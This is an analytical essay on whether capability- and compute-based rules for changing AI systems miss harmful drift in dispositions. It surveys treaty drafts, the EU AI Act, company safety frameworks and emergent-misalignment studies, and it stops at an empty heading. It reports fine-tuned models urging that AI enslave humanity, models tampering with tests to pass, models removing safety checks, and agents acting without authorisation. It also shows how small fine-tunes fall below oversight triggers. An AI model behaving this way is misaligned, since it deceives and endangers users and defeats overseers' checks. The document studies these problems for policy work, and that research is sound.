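# Whether capability-based limits on AI adaptation miss harmful drift in goals and dispositions

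## What is a capability-based limit, and what could it fail to see?

A capability-based limit is a rule that lets people keep changing an AI system after its safety assessment, as long as its measured skill stays below a set level or rate of growth. Some rules use a proxy for skill, such as the amount of computation used in training. AI systems commonly change after release, as developers retrain them, notes about users accumulate in their memory, and engineers rewrite the software around them. Few people want to forbid all of these changes, but many want to forbid a system from making itself, or its successors, steadily more powerful. A rule that separates the two has to measure something, usually what the system can do. But a system's tendencies may also change, such as how readily it takes risks or misleads users, and those changes might not show up in a test of skill.

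### Why the line falls on skill

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the idea that an AI system designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. The idea has a long history, but Conitzer argues that it was abstract until recently. Current systems can program, do research and work coherently over long periods, and AI companies have started to pursue the idea in earnest. The worry is about feedback, in which gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, treats this feedback as the defining feature of recursive self-improvement. No single program has to rewrite its own code, since AI agents, human researchers and automated tests could run the loop together. The analysis also cautions that changing one component does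 not necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

A ban on AI systems that can modify themselves is hard to draft because it could also cover ordinary software. A customer-service system that saves a note about a returning customer has, in a literal sense, changed itself. One US bill would ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, which include the capacity of a system to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On a broad reading, the customer note would count. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for averting human extinction from AI, faces the same problem with its condition that no AI should improve another AI. It limits the condition to "found systems", meaning systems that come out of mathematical optimisation and that no human wrote, which exempts most ordinary software. In *Critique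 of The Narrow Path*, the blogger starship006 (2024) nonetheless judged the plan's safety conditions fairly burdensome. The restriction to found systems also only separates neural networks from hand-written code, so it can't distinguish a routine update of a neural network from a dangerous one.

A rise in capability separates dangerous changes from routine ones, at least in principle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement by changes that make a system "meaningfully more capable" and so feed further changes. If growth in capability is what makes this loop dangerous, limiting that growth addresses the danger directly and still allows bug fixes and personalisation. Such a limit is also convenient because developers already test capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement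 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cap training computation in their draft treaty, but they write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system. They don't because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. This is less of an obstacle for a system that has already adapted, because someone can test it.

In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* likewise defines what it would prohibit by the capabilities that a system exhibits or could easily acquire. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that a bill Representative Ro Khanna planned in September 2026 would go beyond capabilities and also cover models that change their own core objectives.

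### What can change in a deployed system

Adaptation means any change to an AI system after its assessment. The word "system" is wider than "model". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of methods for evaluating AI safety, count as parts of a system the model with its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), its prompts, its scaffold and any databases from which it retrieves text. The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working procedure. Adaptation can reach any of these parts:

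- Further training, which engineers call fine-tuning when it starts from a finished model, alters the weights themselves.
- Stored memory leaves the weights alone but feeds notes from earlier sessions back into the model's input, where they influence later responses.
- Scaffold edits alter the instructions a model receives, the tools it can use or the order in which it works.

A rule about training runs covers weight updates and little else. Scher and colleagues, for instance, count fine-tuning as a training run but exclude prompting from the methods for creating frontier models. A skill test on the finished system has the advantage of applying however the system was adapted.

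Such changes may alter an AI system's capability, disposition or persona. Suppose a restaurant manager has an AI system draw up the weekly rota. Its *capability* is what it can do when it is trying and is well set up for the task, which here means filling every shift without breaking the rules on working hours. Its *disposition* is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. Many rotas would be valid, and the system may regularly give the late shifts to the youngest waiters, or publish the rota before the manager has approved it. Its *persona* is the stable character it presents through its tone, stated values and typical choices. It may be courteous, say it cares about fairness and point out doubtful cases. But its choices may not match its stated values, and it may keep saying it cares about fairness while repeatedly giving the late shifts to the same three people.

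The technical literature usually says "propensity" for disposition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, discuss a case close to the rota, a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but biased by gender or age. It could produce the best allocation if those factors were absent, so its bad allocations don't indicate a lack of skill. Grey and Segerie's example is a system that can write malicious code but consistently does so only when asked. A coding test would not reveal that restraint. Testers looking for a dangerous capability want an upper bound, so they push the system as far as it will go, with extra tools or even extra training. When they are looking for a disposition, they leave the choice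 open and record what the system does by default.

A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour seems organised to bring about, and it can't be observed directly. The manager sees only that the system gives younger staff the late shifts. She may conclude that it is trying to keep the senior staff happy, but the same rotas could come from a pattern in the old rotas it was trained on, or from a note in its memory that a senior waiter once complained. Deleting the note should stop the pattern if the note is responsible, but not if the training data is. A goal is therefore a hypothesis about behaviour, which further behaviour can support or undermine. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says that scientists largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, and that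 alignment research therefore works in practice on behaviour. *Drift* is a change in disposition between an earlier version of a system and a later one, whether or not anyone intended it, and evidence of it also has to start with behaviour.

### The growth test

The simplest capability-based limit compares two versions. Let M be the reference version, the stored one that assessors examined, and let M′ be the version after adaptation. Let C be a score on a fixed suite of tasks and d the growth that the rule permits. The rule is then to accept M′ if

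C(M′) − C(M) ≤ d

A rule with a fixed ceiling L would require C(M′) ≤ L instead, and what follows applies equally to it. The score C is normally an average over N tasks, with 1 for each pass and 0 for each fail. Strictly, C measures performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully displaying it, and C counts only successful displays.

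One task in the suite is to free space on a full server. One version of the model lists the largest files and waits for permission before deleting them. Another deletes an old backup without asking. Both free the space, so both score 1 if the marking covers only the result. The mark doesn't reflect this difference in conduct, so neither does the average or the difference between two averages. Let D(M) be the rate at which M takes risky actions that nobody has authorised. The inequality doesn't include D, so two candidates with the same C receive the same verdict even if their D differs.

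A bad disposition can sometimes lower a system's scores. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very timid system and a very reckless one both choose wrongly. The researchers pushed the tendencies of six families of language models in either direction, and they predicted success on tasks better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. But they had to write easy questions for the purpose, because other factors mostly determine the results on typical test sets. The growth test also limits only gains in score, so a system that loses marks because it has become too reckless still satisfies the inequality.

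Cheating can distort the score in the opposite direction. Grey and Segerie mention an agent that cheated on a task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, so the result didn't show whether it had the relevant skill. If cheating goes undetected, a growing tendency to cheat would look like growing skill, and the limit might then stop the system for the wrong reason.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an office agent that handles 200,000 tasks a week, and its rule lets the agent's score on a suite of 1,000 tasks rise by up to 2 percentage points. After a month of edits to the agent's memory and prompts, the score has risen from 71.8% to 72.1%, or three more tasks passed. This gain is well within both the limit and the noise, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. In the same month, the rate of unauthorised risky actions, such as deleting a file without asking,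 has risen from 0.02% of live tasks to 0.4%, or from 40 a week to 800.

The company accepts the new version. Even if every additional risky action had made its task fail, and the suite had provoked such actions as often as live work does, the score would have fallen by only 0.38 points, and the limit allows a lower score. The score does not record whether actions were authorised, which is a bigger problem here than the rarity of unauthorised ones. Someone logging the agent's actions during those 1,000 tasks could have expected to find about four unauthorised ones, compared with one in every five runs of the suite for the old version.

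### What would count as a real case

We can assume anything in an invented example, but a real case shows a blind spot in a capability-based limit only if the model would have passed the capability test, its disposition changed, and the change was harmful.

We can know that an adapted model would have passed the test only if someone measured its skill on the same tasks before and after the adaptation. If an experiment reports only the harmful behaviour, the model may also have become much more skilled, in which case the limit would have caught it. A model whose skill fell steeply would pass, but it is weaker evidence of a gap in the limit, because a developer would probably withdraw a system that had become much worse at its job anyway. The strongest evidence comes from cases in which skill hardly changed.

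A change in disposition likewise needs a comparison of both versions under the same conditions, and the comparison has to separate disposition from capability, which is hard. Grey and Segerie point out that truthfulness mixes knowledge with honesty, so a model that has learned more facts may give more true answers without having become more honest. Similarly, if a scaffold edit lets an agent delete files for the first time, deletions will go up even though its tendency to act without permission may not have changed. The damage may be just as real, but the increase alone doesn't establish a change in disposition.

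Calling drift harmful requires a stated standard, because drift can also be an improvement, for example if an agent begins to ask for permission more often. More of a good tendency is not always better, though. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model, too much caution can spoil a task, just as too little can. The effects of a tendency also depend on what the system is able to do. *The Singapore Consensus* treats assessing propensities as necessary for judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, which also implies that a bad tendency may do little harm in a system with few capabilities.

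In the table below, "flat" means that skill rose by no more than d, and "up" means that it rose by more.

| | Disposition stable | Disposition changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill flat** | The test accepts a routine adaptation. | The test accepts the system. If the change is harmful, this is the blind spot. |
| **Skill up** | The test stops the growth that it exists to stop. | The test stops the system because of its skill, whatever the change in disposition. |

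The verdict depends only on the row. The limit does stop a harmful change that comes with a large gain in skill, but this protection is accidental and may not last. The developer can remove a tool or two until the score falls below the limit, then resubmit the system and have it accepted with the new disposition intact.

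## What do existing rules and proposals test when an AI system changes?

A rule about changes to AI systems has to specify what starts an assessment (the trigger) and what the assessors then examine. In a car's annual inspection, the date is the trigger, and the mechanic then examines the brakes. If the brakes wear out in March and the inspection is due in September, even a good mechanic won't find the problem for six months. Likewise, assessors may miss a change in an AI system's dispositions, even under a rule that requires a careful study of them, because nothing triggered the study.

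One invented case can be put to all the texts. A company takes a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. The company fine-tunes it on 10,000 sales conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. The model's test scores stay where they were, but it now misleads customers more readily when that helps to close a sale. Several rules measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that a chip performs. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token, so the original training took

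6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the fine-tuning took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The fine-tuning was smaller by a factor of 1.5 million.

### Treaty drafts that count computation

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft regulates training runs by the amount of computation they use. It would ban all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training means any training after a model's first large run, including all further training of models that existed before the agreement. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it beforehand, with the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to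 approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would face no oversight.

The draft counts any computation that optimises a model's parameters as a training run, including fine-tuning, so it covers the sales fine-tune. But the fine-tune takes only 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/2,400 of the 10²² FLOP at which a run must be reported. The company would have to train on some 24 billion tokens, rather than 10 million, to reach that threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. The same chips would finish the sales fine-tune in under five minutes.

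A similar treaty draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Its Article II defines a training run the same way, and its Article IV sets the same three limits. The procedure is somewhat looser because a run may go ahead if the inspectorate hasn't replied within 30 days, though the inspectorate can extend that deadline. The sales fine-tune would again go unreported.

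Both drafts let the inspectorate order a pause if monitoring of a reported run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Inspectors could therefore pause a run that was making a model deceptive, even if it was not making the model more capable. But they would have this power only over runs that use enough computation to require reporting.

The limits on research have the same purpose. Scher and colleagues restrict work that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Their list includes training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. A method for changing a model's values without making it more capable would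 normally fall outside these limits. They would therefore permit research on making models safer, but also work that makes a model's values worse.

The drafts aim to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so it would be unfair to call this omission an oversight. A sales assistant that misleads customers is a matter for other laws. Scher and colleagues are deeply worried about dispositions. They cite current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, and they argue that nobody can give a model a particular goal by adjusting its weights by hand. They conclude that the world should keep systems from becoming capable enough for bad goals to be catastrophic, rather than let capability grow and have inspectors check the goals.

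But one part of their reasoning fits small fine-tunes badly. They set the reporting level at 10²² FLOP partly because models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. This is evidence about models trained from scratch with that much computation. A run of the same size on the 70-billion-parameter model starts from skills that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce, and it can redirect those skills without building them. The 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training would stop large modifications of existing models, but a smaller modification may be enough to change a model's values.

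The draft also provides for testing finished models. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the technical body may test new models to help update the limits on training computation, and it would keep the detailed results secret by default. This provision wouldn't require developers to re-test a model whenever its behaviour changed.

### European law and the planned change

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a different trigger for high-risk systems, those whose intended use affects people's safety or rights. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not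 foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

This definition doesn't require the system to have become more capable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that provide AI agents, classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk. Suppose that after retraining, such an agent finds qualified candidates as often as before but now rejects anyone with a career break when the case is close. If nobody planned for this change and it creates a risk that the provider's safeguards don't address, it is a substantial modification and the provider must repeat the assessment, even though a limit on capability gains would have allowed the change.

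This duty probably wouldn't apply to the company with the sales model because of the Act's scope. Nannini and colleagues list mainly transparency duties under the Act for sales and customer-service agents, though a customer-service agent that feeds into credit or insurance decisions can count as high-risk. Data-protection law and other rules may also apply, but they don't require a new conformity assessment under the AI Act.

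Even for a high-risk system, this trigger already depends on some assessment. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it begins, but it has to look at how the system now behaves to know whether a change has affected compliance. The Act addresses this problem by requiring providers to keep collecting information about a system's performance and risks in use. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), an analysis of AI updates that users can't explain, nonetheless finds the trigger too coarse for its purposes. Retraining, recalibration or a shift in accuracy between groups of people may leave a system compliant and so start no new assessment, but can still alter how far a doctor, for example, should rely on the system's output.

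Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a similar arrangement in American regulation of medical software, in which a manufacturer specifies which changes it expects and how it will control them, then monitors the product in real use.

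Planning changes ahead lets a provider update a system monthly without repeating the full assessment each time. How well this guards against drift depends on what the plan measures. Suppose the provider of the recruitment agent planned monthly retraining on the sole condition that accuracy stay above 90%. Accuracy stays above 90%, but the agent starts to reject people with career breaks. The provider could say that it had planned the retraining and met its condition. A regulator could reply that nobody had planned the new treatment of career breaks, so the exemption for "pre-determined" changes doesn't cover it. The regulator's reading is the better one. A plan that also limited how the agent's treatment of close cases could change would avoid the dispute.

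Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published nothing specifically on behavioural change while an agent is running. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its behavioural drift, so the provider must keep a record that would reveal drift. They also note that the Act's definition of an AI system already mentions adaptiveness after deployment. They read this as covering accumulated memory and adjustment to feedback, which means an agent can change in a way relevant under EU law without anyone retraining it.

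The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The text adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for recruitment and similar uses.

### Who answers for a modified model?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another firm's model, the agent and the model may have different providers. The sales fine-tune therefore raises the question of whether the company has become the provider of a new model.

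Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation in the original training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that threshold corresponds to 5 trillion tokens. The company that modified it used 10 million, or 500,000 times fewer, so it takes on none of a model provider's duties.

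The guidelines treat the one-third figure as an indication of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model poses it if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A change in a model's values could in principle increase systemic risk without increasing capability. The amount of computation would be a poor guide to whether this had happened, because training on 10 million tokens could make a model either more or less honest.

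Developers of models with systemic risk can voluntarily follow the Commission's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter treats a model's propensities, such as misalignment with human intentions, as a source of systemic risk alongside its capabilities, so an assessment can cover what a model tends to do. Developers who sign the Code agree to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to think that their justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. This can happen without a gain in capability. For example, a loss of honesty would undermine a justification that relied on the model being honest.

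The developer still has a duty to notice the loss. If its own fine-tuning made a model with systemic risk more deceptive, the developer might have to revise its report. A customer that made the same change with the same data would remain far below the one-third level and have no report to revise.

### Company policies that start from capability

AI developers have written their own policies for severe risks, and most were initially based on capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares these policies and finds capability thresholds in nine, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To see how these policies would treat a change in values, suppose the developer itself does the sales fine-tune on a model it already offers to the public.

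Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The 2025 version also covers models that might undermine human control, but it assesses them by the reasoning skills they would need to do so. A model that already had those skills and became more willing to use them would not cross a new level. The fine-tuned sales model, whose scores stayed flat, would not cross one either.

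OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical designation in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Astra met the threshold because of these skills, and the announcement considers its behaviour as part of the response, discussing alignment and monitoring alongside protection against criminal use.

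OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, covers more than the *Preparedness Framework*, although OpenAI (2026) calls the older document its continuing foundation. The newer document allows but does not require risk assessment at any point in a model's life, including after release. Assessments may draw on monitoring and investigations of serious incidents, and the risks covered include loss of control over a model. The trade site Blockport describes the binding requirements in *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk, and at least every six months it must consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

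The fine-tuned sales model meets neither of the first two conditions, because its capabilities are the same and nobody has connected it to anything new. If it is among the most capable models, it would still get a review every six months. Scheduled reviews can catch any kind of drift, as long as the reviewers examine behaviour.

### Reviews that follow the stage of use

In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI then tightened its controls, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and began to rewrite its safety rules. A developer can evidently react to a model's behaviour without a written rule requiring it to, but outsiders can't count on it doing so.

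The newer rules impose duties at particular points in a model's development. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it is released to the public. The company lists alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour under internal use.

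This kind of trigger doesn't depend on scores. A new model must pass a review before OpenAI's staff may use it, even if it is no more skilled than the last one. If the review includes alignment tests, it might detect that alignment has worsened. This closes much of the gap for new models.

It does less for a model that changes after release, because there is no later stage to move to. A developer might treat the sales fine-tune as a new model and send it through all the reviews, or treat it as an update to a released product. New instructions or accumulated memory are even less likely to count as a move between stages. OpenAI would have to rely on continued monitoring in these cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment among the company's methods, along with fixed sets of tests and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.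 Monitoring can detect drift at any time, but a separate rule is needed to set out what the developer must do when drift is found.

### Anthropic's separate triggers for public and internal models

Anthropic's policy separates triggers from contents more visibly than the others do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, the company defined capability levels, matched each level to safeguards, and promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced much of this with regular reports on overall risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks.

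Between its regular reports, Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis covers how the model's capabilities and propensities affect earlier conclusions, but only an increase in capability triggers it. If Anthropic fine-tuned a public model and the model's capability scores did not change, this commitment would not require a new analysis, however much the model's propensities had changed.

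Anthropic applies a different test to models that only its staff use. It promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. These risks come from automated research or from "high-stakes misalignment", which means sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily. A model that had become more willing to sabotage its successor's training could meet this condition without becoming more skilled. The promise about internal models therefore covers changes in disposition more broadly than the promise about public models does.

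The policy gives a reason to watch internal models closely, which is that Anthropic expects high-stakes misalignment in the near term to matter most inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge their safety. That doesn't explain why reporting on a public model should wait until the next regular report if its propensities have worsened but its capabilities haven't improved. Still, a trigger based on risk depends on the company's judgement that risk has risen, which is harder for an outsider to check than a test score.

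The regular reports fill part of the gap. Every three to six months, whether or not a model has changed, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with the results of capability and alignment evaluations for all models publicly deployed on a given date. A report may appear up to 30 days after the date it covers, and the next may follow six months later, so a public model that changed the day after the first coverage date might go about seven months before a Risk Report covered the change. A version released after one coverage date and withdrawn before the next might appear in no Risk Report, although Anthropic also publishes a document called a system card when it releases a new model.

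The policy's recommendations for the whole industry also address dispositions. The threshold for high-stakes misalignment depends on how much people rely on a system, what sensitive assets it can reach, and whether it has a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge, but not on whether it is inclined to sabotage anything. Once a system crosses the threshold, its developer should argue that it will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic writes that this argument may at first be simple and rely heavily on the system's limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument would probably need to include evidence that the system lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

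Capability also helps determine when outside review is required. Anthropic promises a full external review whenever a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The reviewers must have expertise in evaluating dangerous propensities as well as capabilities. Below the threshold, Anthropic is working toward outside review, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one.

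The table shows how each text would treat a small fine-tune that changes a model's values but not its skill. In the two treaty drafts, Google DeepMind's framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's off-cycle analysis of public models, any duty to examine behaviour comes only after a trigger based on computation or capability.

| Text | What sets off a duty | What assessors then examine | Would the fine-tune set it off? |
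|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | A training run above 10²² FLOP | Code, data and techniques, then capabilities and behaviour during the run | No |
| Treaty draft published with the book, *Article IV* | A training run above 10²² FLOP | Code and data, then capabilities and behaviour during the run | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Only if the system is high-risk and the change affects compliance or purpose |
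| Commission guidelines on modified models | A modification that uses over a third of the original computation | The duties of a model provider | No |
| EU Code of Practice, report updates | Loss of the justification for accepting the model's risks | Systemic risks, including those from propensities | Possibly, if the model has systemic risk and its own developer made the change |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A Critical Capability Level | Risks and safeguards at that level | No |
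| *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No |
| *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI | Changed capabilities, riskier integrations or the six-monthly review | Severe risks, including loss of control | Only at the six-monthly review, for the most capable models |
| November 2026 stage reviews, OpenAI | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | Safety at the next stage, with alignment tests for internal use | Only if OpenAI treats the result as a new model |
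| Off-cycle analysis of public models, Anthropic | A significant gain in capability | Capabilities and propensities | No |
| Off-cycle analysis of internal models, Anthropic | A significant rise in risk | Capabilities and propensities | Only if Anthropic judges that risk has risen significantly |
| Regular Risk Reports, Anthropic | The calendar, every three to six months | Capability and alignment evaluations, and overall risk | No, but the next report covers the model if it is still public |

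## Can further training change a model's values while its skills stay the same?

The sales fine-tune was an invented case, but researchers have run real experiments much like it. In the best-known ones, training a model on a few thousand flawed examples about one narrow subject changed how it answered questions on very different subjects. These experiments leave little doubt that a small amount of training can worsen a model's dispositions. They provide less evidence about skill, because researchers usually check whether the altered model still gives coherent answers, which it could do even after losing some skills.

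### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. A later version of the study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, *人工知能* (2026).

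The training was meant to produce that result, but it also had an unintended effect on the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes answered other questions with harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow, flawed examples. They also found it in other models, including Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The questions were chosen because they might bring out such answers, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower.

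A control experiment also trained models on insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant in the original examples slipped flaws into the work of someone who hadn't asked for them.

The 6,000 examples are fewer than the 10,000 conversations in the sales fine-tune, which fell far below every computation threshold. A coding test that checks only whether a program gives the right output would also accept insecure code, just as the test in the server example accepted a deletion without permission. So a model like this could satisfy a limit on skill. Showing that its skill held steady would take separate evidence, because the 20% rate doesn't measure skill.

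### Bad advice, cheating and human mistakes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. An automated judge scored the answers to 44 questions from Betley and colleagues, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Because such judges make mistakes, the researchers also read a sample of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

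They then moved beyond code to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

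Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers, and it became more misaligned as training went on. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the training couldn't have described a malicious character in detail. But later checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) were also less coherent, so the researchers reported the last one with fewer than 5% incoherent answers.

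All of these models learned to give wrong answers, so they would probably do worse on tests of the same subject, which makes them weaker evidence that capability tests can miss changes in values. Better evidence may be a result by Turner and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent. Such high coherence makes it hard to attribute the misalignment to a broken model. But it doesn't show that the models kept their skills, since a model could write fluent, relevant answers and still score ten points lower on a mathematics test than it did before.

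Other researchers have reproduced the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad, but much greater on some questions than on others. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without becoming more broadly misaligned. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and had better alignment elsewhere.

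Two OpenAI experiments found that learning to cheat had limited effects on a model's other behaviour. In one, a model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that checked its code, and by the end of training it tried this about 80% of the time. It still scored 0% on the main misalignment test, as did a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of similar cheating. But both models had become worse in less dramatic ways, which the test missed because it measured malice. Compared with versions that hadn't learned to cheat, they more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of an objective. Other researchers have since found wider effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by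 MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on overt cheating increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts.

The other experiment used mistakes that people had made, including vulnerable functions from real software and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Training on some of this data made GPT-4o misaligned, but also incoherent. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that exceeded their incoherence limit, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Harmless human data had nearly the same effect as flawed data, which suggests that this misalignment was a different phenomenon. A sceptic can fairly say the striking results come from data that researchers made bad on purpose, usually by having another language model write it.

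How much this should reassure a developer depends on what is in its training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. Few companies would knowingly train on so much bad advice, but an attacker might supply it, or a faulty grader might reward it. Training on harmless data also made one OpenAI model without safety training up to three times more misaligned, but only in narrow areas where it had already behaved badly, and the model stayed coherent.

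The misalignment was easy to undo. When a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code was trained on about 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Because 120 examples probably taught the model little about programming, the quick recovery is indirect evidence that training can greatly change a model's disposition while leaving most of its knowledge unchanged.

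### How a character carries over

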